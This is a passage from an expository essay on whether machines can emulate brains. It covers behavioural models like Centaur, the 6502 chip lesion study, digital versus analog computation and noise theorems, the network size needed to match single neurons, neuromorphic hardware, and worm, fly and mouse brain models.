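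Binz and colleagues, for example, used Centaur to improve a formula for how people choose between two products. People in the experiment saw whether each of four experts had rated the products positively. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's opinion to break ties. The team turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had not. In these cases people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority, so the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of misfit, where lower is better, the improved formula scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

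A short formula and a network with 70 billion parameters matched people's choices about equally well. They work in different ways, so their success can't show that people use either method. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* found something similar in five datasets on learning, where AI-written programs fitted the data as well as neural networks did. The best-fitting programs were long, repetitive and hard to interpret, and the researchers learned more from simpler ones that fitted less well.

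Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether language models without Centaur's special training on human choices could match its results. They used the decision game on which Binz and colleagues had based their claims about both behaviour and the brain. Given only information about how the game worked, other models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without this training could also match brain scans closely. This weakens the idea that training on human choices made Centaur's processing more like a person's, although one game is a small sample.

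Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. They want researchers to judge a model by how closely its structure resembles the mind's, how many things it can do, and how closely it matches human performance, though they don't demand a perfect copy. This standard is close to what very hard AI requires, but researchers would still have to find out what the mind's structure is.

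### Looking inside a chip

If behaviour is not enough, researchers can look inside the system. Jonas and Kording did this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understood and that ran early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulation that could run the original software. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons in a human brain. The behaviours they studied were the chip running the start of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

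Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying people or animals in whom it is damaged. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three from starting, and disabling any of the remaining 385 affected only one or two. The transistors form simple circuits that do things like add binary digits, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that is broken. A careless investigator who saw only *Donkey Kong* fail might wrongly conclude that the disabled transistor was specific to that game.

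The researchers also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found some that varied strongly, but these had no direct role in controlling brightness. With another method, they searched for patterns shared by many transistors and found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They could recognise these only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed that the chip follows a stored list of instructions.

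Brains may be easier to study than chips in some respects. For example, damage to certain areas on the left side of the brain reliably affects speech, whereas a general-purpose chip has no part devoted to one game. Jonas and Kording also used only a few behaviours, and an investigator who could write programs for the chip would learn more by choosing revealing ones, as Angluin's learner does. But these are differences of degree, and the study is still good evidence that complete recordings and standard methods of analysis do not automatically produce an explanation.

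There may also be mathematical limits. *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes theorems by Patricia Rich and colleagues showing that, when a scientist knows something of a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour, finding a short explanation that fits both is intractable in general. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, suggests that complexity may be one reason neuroscientists have found so few reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour. As with Ingenia, a problem that is intractable in general may be manageable for the systems that exist, so these results give scientists reason for caution but do not prove that they will fail.

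The chip is also an encouraging example for people who want to copy brains. The enthusiasts' simulation worked, although the methods that Jonas and Kording later applied to the simulation could not explain it. To build it, the enthusiasts needed to know how a transistor behaves and which transistors are connected, but not how *Donkey Kong* works. As with copying a computer's disk, it helped that engineers had designed the parts to be simple.

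### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even a learner who predicts a machine perfectly may be wrong about how it works. The box with the lamp might contain a wheel with three positions, one of them lit, or a wheel with six positions, two opposite ones lit. The lamp behaves the same way in both cases, however many times anyone presses the button. Angluin's method would describe both boxes as having three states, because it finds the smallest machine with the right behaviour. No method can do better if the lamp's behaviour is its only evidence.

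In the terms used for the sorting machines, learning from behaviour can produce a simulation but can't guarantee an emulation. This limit is not an objection to human-level AI. A system trained on human behaviour may fall short of human level for practical reasons, as Centaur does, but none of these theorems proves that it must. For very hard AI, the difference between simulation and emulation matters even if the training succeeds completely.

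Investigators can narrow the gap by counting more things as behaviour, such as response times and the effects of damage. Suppose the contact that lights the lamp wears out at one position of the wheel. A box with three positions will never light again, but a box with six will light half as often as before. Damage can therefore distinguish mechanisms that behave identically when intact, just as timing can distinguish the sorting machines. Binz and colleagues had nearly four million response times, and found that people tended to be slower when Centaur's predictions of their choices were less certain. This is only weak evidence in Centaur's favour, because two systems can be uncertain about the same choices for different reasons.

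Language models learn from text, and very little of it records how long people took to think of something, what they nearly said instead, or how an injury changed them. Engineers would need much more evidence of this kind, and probably measurements from inside the brain, to get a machine to learn the brain's methods as well as its results.

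## Can digital steps stand in for analog processes?

Even if engineers had every measurement they wanted from inside a brain, modeling it on an ordinary computer would still require them to round each voltage to a fixed number of digits and move time forward in steps. Neurons do neither, so the model would contain errors. Whether these errors matter depends on how big they get and what the machine is for.

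### Turing's reply

In 1950, Turing considered the objection that a machine with separate states could not mimic the nervous system, because a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He agreed that such a machine must differ from a continuous one, but thought that an interrogator in the imitation game could not take advantage of the difference.

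Turing's example was the differential analyser, an analog machine for solving equations. If someone asks one for the value of π, it will type something close to 3.1416. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will type, but it can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random from a list:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 6% |

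If the analyser's errors follow these percentages, an interrogator who asks each machine a hundred times will get 3.14 about 55 times from each. The digital machine doesn't need true randomness to do this. It could base its choices on the decimal digits of π, as Turing mentioned elsewhere in the paper.

This reply is a good one for human-level AI, where only the kind of answer matters. It is incomplete for very hard AI, because a program that picks from a list of five numbers works nothing like a differential analyser. The program would have to closely follow the analog process itself.

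### One neuron, step by step

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is simple enough to solve exactly, so a stepped calculation can be compared with the exact answer. Let *V* be the rise in the neuron's voltage above its resting level. A steady input pushes *V* towards 25 millivolts, and the neuron fires when *V* reaches 20 millivolts. *V* changes at the rate d*V*/d*t* = (25 − *V*)/20, where 20 is the neuron's time constant in milliseconds, so it rises more slowly as it gets closer to 25.

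The exact solution is *V* = 25(1 − e<sup>−*t*/20</sup>). This reaches 20 when e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> is 1/5, which happens at 20 ln 5, or 32.19 milliseconds.

A digital computer can take steps of one millisecond and add (25 − *V*)/20 to the voltage *V* each time. The voltage goes from 0 to 1.25, then to 2.44. It is 19.90 after 31 steps and 20.16 after 32, so the model neuron fires at 32 milliseconds. With steps a tenth as long, the computer adds a tenth as much each time and gets closer to the exact answer.

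| Calculation | Firing time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 32.19 |
| Steps of 1 ms | 32 |
| Steps of 0.1 ms | 32.2 |
| Exact, with the input 1% stronger | 31.41 |

Making the input 1% stronger moves the firing time by 0.78 milliseconds, which is about four times the error from the long steps and about seventy times the error from the short ones. The long steps happen to be fairly accurate for this input. If the input pushes the voltage towards 24 millivolts instead, the exact firing time is 35.84 milliseconds. The long steps then give 35 milliseconds, while the short steps are still close at 35.8.

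A real neuron's input probably varies by more than 1%, since synapses release different numbers of packets of neurotransmitter from one spike to the next. So other neurons can't rely on a spike arriving at 32.19 milliseconds rather than 32.20. If a program's errors from computing in steps are much smaller than the neuron's own variation, the program loses nothing the brain could use. These errors may all go in the same direction, but an engineer can make them as small as necessary by shortening the steps.

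### What shorter steps cannot fix

The calculation assumed we knew the neuron's equation. Suppose an undiscovered current weakens the input by 10%, so that the input pushes the voltage towards 22.5 millivolts. The real neuron will fire at 43.9 milliseconds, but a program that leaves out the current will give 32.2 milliseconds, however short its steps. Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel (2023), in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, write that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system "whose defining equations are known". Nobody knows all the equations for a brain. An analog computer wired with the wrong equation would also give the wrong answer, even though it doesn't work in steps.

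Errors can also grow when neurons affect one another. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills someone a year later. If timing errors in a network double every 10 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 milliseconds will pass 10 milliseconds after ten doublings, or a tenth of a second. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would delay this by only about another tenth of a second.

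No digital model could predict the individual spikes of such a network for long. As with weather models, a digital model can still be useful if its typical behaviour matches the network's.

Rounding can occasionally spoil even the typical behaviour. For example, a process might start with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly double it and drop the whole-number part. In exact arithmetic, nearly every starting number gives values that wander over the full range forever. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so a computer that keeps fifty binary digits loses one at each step. After fifty steps the value is 0, and it stays there.

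The program can avoid this by putting a random digit in the empty last place at each step, so that the values keep wandering as they should. A brain model can similarly include the noise that real neurons have, and its makers can check that shorter steps don't change its overall behaviour. Chaos is therefore a reason to test digital models carefully, but it doesn't show that they must fail.

### Infinite precision

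All this assumes that the brain's quantities matter only to a limited precision. If every digit of a voltage mattered, no digital computer could store enough of them. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) worked out what a network could do if its connection strengths were infinitely precise.

Their network has a fixed number of units, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit adds up the other units' numbers and the inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. It replaces a total below 0 with 0 and a total above 1 with 1. If all the strengths are ordinary fractions, the network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. But for any yes-or-no question about strings of binary digits, including the halting problem, the network can find the answer if one strength is a suitably chosen irrational number, although it may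 take exponentially long.

All programs can be put in a numbered list, and a single decimal can record which of them eventually stop. Its first digit is 1 if the first program stops and 0 if it doesn't, its second digit does the same for the second program, and so on. A network with this number as one of its connection strengths could solve the halting problem by looking up the right digit. Siegelmann and Sontag do something similar, encoding an endless series of logic circuits in one number written in base 9.

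So the extra power comes from the exact value of the connection strength, not from the way the network works. No program can calculate all the digits of that value, so an engineer would have no general way to choose the right strength. Even if a brain had the right strength by chance, reading the hundredth digit would require a connection accurate to about one part in 10<sup>100</sup>.

Siegelmann and Sontag admit that their result may be irrelevant to brains if neurons are imprecise. They also suggest that the brain's physical constants may be exact and only our measurements of them imprecise. But even exact constants would make the result relevant only if their later digits affected what the brain does, and noise prevents this.

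### What noise does

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied networks in which noise randomly changes the state slightly at every step. The network only had to give the right answer with a probability above one half by some fixed margin. They proved that such a network can answer only the questions that a finite automaton can. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of separate states, like Turing's wheel and lamp. The result holds for any reasonable kind of noise, however weak, even if the network has unlimited time and infinitely precise connection strengths. It also holds for networks of spiking neurons.

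Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. It could start with the number 1, halve it for each opening bracket and double it for each closing one, and check that it ends at 1. Without noise, this works for any number of brackets. With noise of about 0.001, it stops working after about ten opening brackets, because 1/1,024 and 1/2,048 are impossible to tell apart. More units would help, but any fixed number of them would eventually run out of distinguishable values.

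Brains can still do a great deal within this limit. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its storage is fixed, but it has an enormous number of states. A person can get around the limit by writing on paper, as a laptop can by using another disk. The theorem means that, at least in this type of model, a large enough digital machine can have any ability that smoothly varying signals give a noisy brain.

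The proof covers networks that work in separate time steps and give yes-or-no answers. Other theorems cover machines that run continuously. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, the computer scientist Olivier Bournez explains that an idealised analog computer has exactly the power of a Turing machine if its results must withstand arbitrarily small disturbances.

This is consistent with Maass and Orponen's finding that noise reduces an analog machine to a finite automaton, because the two results assume different levels of precision. Bournez points out that precision plays the role of memory in an analog machine. If an engineer can always reduce the noise further for a longer task, the machine has the equivalent of a Turing machine's endless tape. If the noise stays at a fixed level, as it does in a brain, the memory is limited. The analog machine can't compute anything a digital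 one can't in either case.

According to *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, analog neural networks are weaker still when their noise resembles a bell curve, because their answers can then depend only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs. Such noise can always produce a very large disturbance, so every trace of an early input eventually disappears.

An analog machine might compute the same things as a digital one but much faster. This is harder to judge, because running the same analog process at double speed halves the time without making the task any easier. Bournez therefore measures the distance the machine's state travels instead of the time it takes. For machines that follow a standard family of differential equations, the tasks that need only a polynomial distance are exactly those that a Turing machine can do in polynomial time. By this measure, these machines can't efficiently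 do any task that a digital computer can't.

### Whether the brain does something non-computable

Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do. His main argument uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any program that prints only true statements of arithmetic, Gödel's method constructs a statement that amounts to "this program will never print this statement". Printing the statement would make it false, so the program never prints it, and the statement is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and recognize a truth that the program cannot print. Penrose concludes that mathematicians are not running any such program, and looks to quantum physics for what algorithms lack.

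The main reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if they know that the program never prints a falsehood. Nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human brain. Mathematicians also sometimes make mistakes, so a program that matched them would make mistakes too, and the argument would not apply to it.

Known physics also doesn't supply the non-computable process that Penrose needs. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* notes that quantum computers may change what machines can compute efficiently, but not what they can compute at all. Penrose therefore needs a physical process that nobody has discovered, and it would have to affect what neurons do. This doesn't prove that the brain is computable, but the Gödel argument gives no good reason to think that it isn't. Chalmers pointed out that even if Penrose were right, engineers might be able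 to build a machine that used the same process.

### How large a network it takes to match one neuron

The integrate-and-fire model leaves out most of what happens in a neuron's branches. To find out how much this matters, researchers have measured how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce a realistic neuron's behaviour. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes the best-known study of this kind, which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London first published in 2021.

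The researchers started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron, from a rat's cortex. The model divides the cell's branches into short pieces and calculates the voltage in each one using differential equations. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its response. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the input spikes alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

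An integrate-and-fire neuron needed only one artificial unit, while the pyramidal cell needed a network of five to eight layers. The first network that worked for the pyramidal cell had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the inputs from the previous 153 milliseconds. Given a millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network rated firing as more likely in the first about 99.1% of the time. That score is excellent, but it doesn't mean the network predicted 99.1% of the spikes correctly, because the cell is silent in most milliseconds.

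Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which are molecules at synapses whose effect depends on the local voltage. Because of this dependence, two neighbouring synapses can have more effect together than the sum of what each does alone. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model and adjusted its input to keep the average firing rate the same, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

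This study could suggest that a digital copy of the brain would need a deep network for every neuron, but later work makes the task look less daunting. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that the original network had to be so large because its design did not suit the task. They built an artificial neuron with memory units whose contents fade at different rates, and trained it on the same data.

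| Type of network | Parameters needed to match the pyramidal cell |
|---|---|
| The 2021 design | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron that first adds up neighbouring synapses | 8,000 |

The last version needs fewer than a thousandth of the original parameters. The size of the 2021 network therefore depends as much on its design as on the neuron, and a better design might need even fewer parameters. For a brain of a hundred billion equally complicated neurons, each with its own parameters, the total falls from 10<sup>18</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. This is still a huge number, and the right values would also have to be found.

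Both studies matched a simulated cell rather than a living one, so they can't show whether the simulation left something out. The simulated cell's synapses also had fixed strengths, whereas a real neuron's synapses change with learning. But the studies show that a digital network working in one-millisecond steps can closely match a set of continuous equations. A brain model made of such networks could match the output of neurons without reproducing what happens inside them.

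Modellers already use this kind of substitution. Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained artificial networks to speed up simulations of cortical circuits. Other modellers have kept the detailed equations. *Jaxley* describes a digital simulation that recognises handwritten digits using 64 detailed neurons, between a layer of simpler input neurons and one of output neurons. It has about 106,000 trained parameters, including the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the ion channels. Ordinary networks can do this task easily, but this one did it using simulated voltages.

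### Speed and energy

A digital computer may be able to imitate a brain but take too long or use too much power. In 1950 Turing wasn't worried about speed, because the parts of computers that could serve as nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than real ones. He thought this would leave a "margin of safety". But a computer has to do many operations to imitate one neuron. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, even an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 10,000 updates for each simulated second, and a hundred billion of them need 10<sup>15</sup>. Realistic neurons need far more. Some of their processes are very fast and others slow, so a simple program has to take short steps throughout to follow the fast ones.

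An analog computer changes continuously instead of in steps. To model the integrate-and-fire neuron, an engineer connects a circuit called an integrator so that its output voltage follows the neuron's equation, rising at a rate proportional to 25 − *V*. The circuit can also run much faster than the neuron. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, written partly by employees of the analog computer maker anabrid, says that the company's machines can run up to about 10,000 times faster than the basic rate of one unit per second. At that speed, the neuron's 32 milliseconds would take about 3 microseconds.

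Analog circuits can also multiply and add in very few steps. If 2 volts are applied to a component with a conductance of 4, and 3 volts to a component with a conductance of 5, the currents are 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 15. If both flow into the same wire, they add up to 23. Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums like this. According to Jaeger and colleagues, updating the effect of one connection takes hundreds of transistor switches in a digital simulation, but only one voltage pulse in a suitable analog device.

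The main drawback of analog computing is limited precision. Adding one binary digit doubles the precision of a digital number, but doubling the precision of an analog signal requires halving the noise. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* says that the energy and chip area this requires can grow exponentially with the number of digits. Analog circuits are therefore best for rough calculations, and digital circuits for precise ones. Analog circuits may still suit brain models, because neurons are noisy too.

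Errors also build up during a long calculation. The same paper describes an analog computer that used 250 points to calculate how heat spreads along a line, and its error grew as it ran. An analog computer also needs a separate integrator for each changing quantity, so a large model needs a large machine. A digital computer can use the same circuit for millions of quantities in turn, though this takes longer.

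Converting signals between analog and digital form can use more energy than the analog computation itself. An analog machine saves the most energy if it keeps its signals analog throughout, but small errors then pass from one stage to the next. A digital circuit avoids this by restoring each signal to a clear 0 or 1.

### Mortal computation

Analog chips have another disadvantage, which the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described in 2022. No two analog components are exactly alike. Suppose that a component on one chip passes 10% more current than it should, so the network learns to use a setting of 10 to get an effect of 11. If an engineer copies that setting to a chip where the same component passes 10% too little current, the effect will be 9. With millions of such differences, the copied network may not work properly.

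Hinton called this kind of computation "mortal". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his explanation that the learned values are useful only on one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because a program can run on any number of machines and outlast them.

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains why engineers might accept mortality. Hardware saves the most energy when it computes with its own physics instead of imitating the process digitally, but then manufacturing differences between chips affect the results. A network can learn to compensate for these differences if it trains on the chip it will run on. However, the usual training method, backpropagation, is difficult to run on analog hardware because it must calculate how much each connection contributed to an error and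 send this information back through the network.

Equilibrium propagation is one alternative. The circuit first settles into a stable state for a given input, then settles again while a weak force nudges its output towards the right answer. Each connection changes by an amount that depends only on how its own voltage differs between the two states. Differences between components matter less because the same circuit is used for training and for the task itself.

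*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AI with general intelligence may need this kind of computation. Its energy savings are a good reason to explore it, but they don't show that human-level AI needs it. The language models that write software and help prove theorems are immortal. A company can run thousands of identical copies of one, all with everything learned in a single training run.

Mortality is more relevant to very hard AI. Human brains are mortal in Hinton's sense, since a pianist can teach someone else to play but can't transfer the settings of their synapses. If engineers built analog machines that worked like brains, they might have to educate each one separately, the way Turing proposed to educate his child machine. It would also be hard to put a scan of a particular person's brain on analog chips, because engineers would have to correct for the peculiarities of every component.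 A digital emulation would not have this problem, as long as the scan captured what mattered.

### Brain-inspired chips in 2026

Engineers have already built neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips, which work more like a brain than ordinary processors do. These chips usually keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and many communicate with spikes. They save energy because they do little work for neurons that aren't firing.

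But two of the best-known brain-inspired chips, Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, calculate their neurons digitally. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 spiking neurons in steps of one millisecond, like the longer steps in the example above.

The largest systems have more than a billion neurons. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that one Loihi 2 chip can have up to a million neurons, and that Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 of these chips. China's Darwin Monkey has more than two billion neurons and a hundred billion synapses on 960 chips, and uses about 2,000 watts.

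A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses about 20 watts. Darwin Monkey uses about a millionth of a watt per neuron, roughly 4,000 times as much as the brain does. Its neurons are much simpler than pyramidal cells and average only about 50 synapses each, compared with thousands in the brain. A chip's neuron count measures its capacity, but engineers would still have to know how to connect the neurons.

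Energy savings vary with the task and with what the researchers count. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models on several Loihi 2 chips used as little as a tenth of the energy they used on edge GPUs (small graphics processors for devices outside data centres). *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that SpiNNaker2 had clear advantages in speed and energy only while the network was running. Communicating with the chip took ten to a hundred times as much energy as communicating with an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, which cancelled much of the benefit.

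*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that spiking networks are still hard to train and that the software tools are immature. Most of these chips can't train a network, so engineers train it on graphics processors and then transfer it to the chip. According to the paper, the chips will probably be useful in robots and small devices sooner than in data centres. There is little sign so far that human-level AI will depend on them.

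### Which machine very hard AI would need

An objection to digital machines would rule out very hard AI only if analog machines were inadequate too. For human-level AI, the theorems and examples above give no reason to think digital machines are inadequate.

For very hard AI, a digital computer can follow the brain's procedure to any useful precision if its makers know the equations. The machine probably needs analog parts only if it has to undergo the same kind of physical process as the brain.

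Engineers know much less about designing analog machines of this kind than digital ones. Jaeger and colleagues argue that Turing's theory describes step-by-step reasoning, whereas most of what a brain does is more like walking to the refrigerator, with a constant flow of signals from the senses and to the muscles. The timing of these signals matters, but textbooks on Turing's theory "never mention seconds". Jaeger and colleagues are trying to develop a theory of what different physical processes can compute. Without one, engineers who want to build an analog brain must find out largely by experiment which materials and circuits will work.

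## How much of a brain has been reproduced so far?

Nobody has reproduced the whole brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have built models that predict some of what a worm, a fly or a mouse does, and others with as many neurons as a human brain. A model's size is little help in judging how faithful it is. It is more useful to know how much of the model comes from measurements rather than guesses, and whether its makers tested it in ways it could have failed.

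### The worm

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. The work took 15 years because they traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens, through printed images of thin slices. The map combines parts of several worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

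For decades modellers had little data besides this map, which leaves out the strengths of the connections. To measure a neuron's electrical properties, an experimenter has to cut open an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to one cell at a time, so these measurements cover only a few neurons. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to signal with graded voltages rather than spikes, so modellers couldn't use a standard model of a spiking neuron.

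OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, filled many of the gaps with values from other animals. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version its members described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals both ways. It has 136 detailed neurons, and its makers compared five of them with electrical recordings. They adjusted the synapses until the model's neurons rose and fell in activity together about as much as they do in real worms. The simulated worm then moved towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. This is real progress, but it covers only one behaviour and less than half of the nervous system. The match with neural activity is also weak evidence, because the team had adjusted the synapses to produce it.

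Newer recordings supply some of what was missing. Researchers have made neurons glow when active, which let them record about 150 neurons at once in the heads of freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds, and predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

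The most informative experiment, reported by Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring map directly. They activated neurons with light and watched how others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, and the signals differed from what models based on anatomy predicted. Tests on mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from signals that bypass synapses.

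Many such signals are neuropeptides, small molecules that a neuron releases and that can act on neurons it isn't connected to. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this "wireless" network. Several of the network's hubs are neurons that scientists had hardly studied, and a modeller who relied on synapses could easily have thought them unimportant.

Modellers can now test their models against the measured signals. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, describes stimulating simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map that could be compared with the real one.

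Nobody has built a faithful copy of the worm in the nearly forty years since its wiring was mapped, and critics of brain copying can fairly cite this. But for most of that time nobody could record or stimulate many of the worm's neurons, so the delay is stronger evidence that a wiring map is not enough than that copying a brain is impossible.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent the equivalent of 33 years of full-time work correcting its mistakes.

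*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of 127,400 fruit fly neurons, built from the map. They are all leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same properties. The more synapses a connection has, the stronger it is. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the sending neuron's likely neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images.

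That left one number to choose, the effect of a single synapse. The team set it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, so its firing indicates that the fly would start to feed. At the chosen synapse strength, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

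The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of them caused it. The model was therefore correct for about 95% of the types, but always predicting no movement would have been correct for about 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis. The more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do.

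It also made predictions that would have been hard to make from the map alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. The team had set the synapse strength using feeding, so grooming was a fairly independent test. Experiments also confirmed the model's prediction that certain taste neurons discourage feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

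Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions against experiments, some new and some already in the literature. Of these predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% without the test of 106 types. The wiring mattered, since sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Phantom would not trigger feeding. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and may work by silencing a neuron that normally holds feeding back. A living brain is always active, but the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, along with gap junctions, hunger and learning.

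### A fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu works, showed a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. The engineers connected Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the simulated body senses into activity in selected sensory neurons. It then takes the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body and converts it into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons.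 The engineers chose many of the conversion rules by hand, and the visual model had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, determine how the legs move, and engineers had trained them to imitate real flies. This is the Carboncopies Foundation's main objection, since a body with such controllers can turn even poor signals into convincing movement.

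In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the body to the model's 82 sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the model's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but the artificial network had done all the learning, and a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring.

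Eon built its fly somewhat differently, but in both cases the walking is no evidence that the brain model is accurate. The fly's responses to sugar and dust are better supported, because Shiu and colleagues had tested those circuits in real flies. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

A new map of a male fly's nervous system inspired more demonstrations later in 2026, including flies that appeared to play the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not cover the full path from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on one piece of music and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

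### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was awake, so they have both the wiring and the activity of the same piece of brain. However, by January 2025 people had checked the output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

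Some of the best predictions of activity in mouse cortex come from a neural network that does not use data on how the neurons are wired. Eric Wang and colleagues trained it on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching videos, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The network predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's pupil position and running speed. Most of the network is a shared core trained on data from eight mice. For a new mouse, the researchers keep the core and retrain only the parts that handle the inputs and outputs.

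The network predicted responses to videos that were not in its training data, and its simulated neurons responded most strongly to edges at the same angles as the real neurons did. The model is a simulation rather than an emulation because its core was not designed to have the connections of a mouse's cortex.

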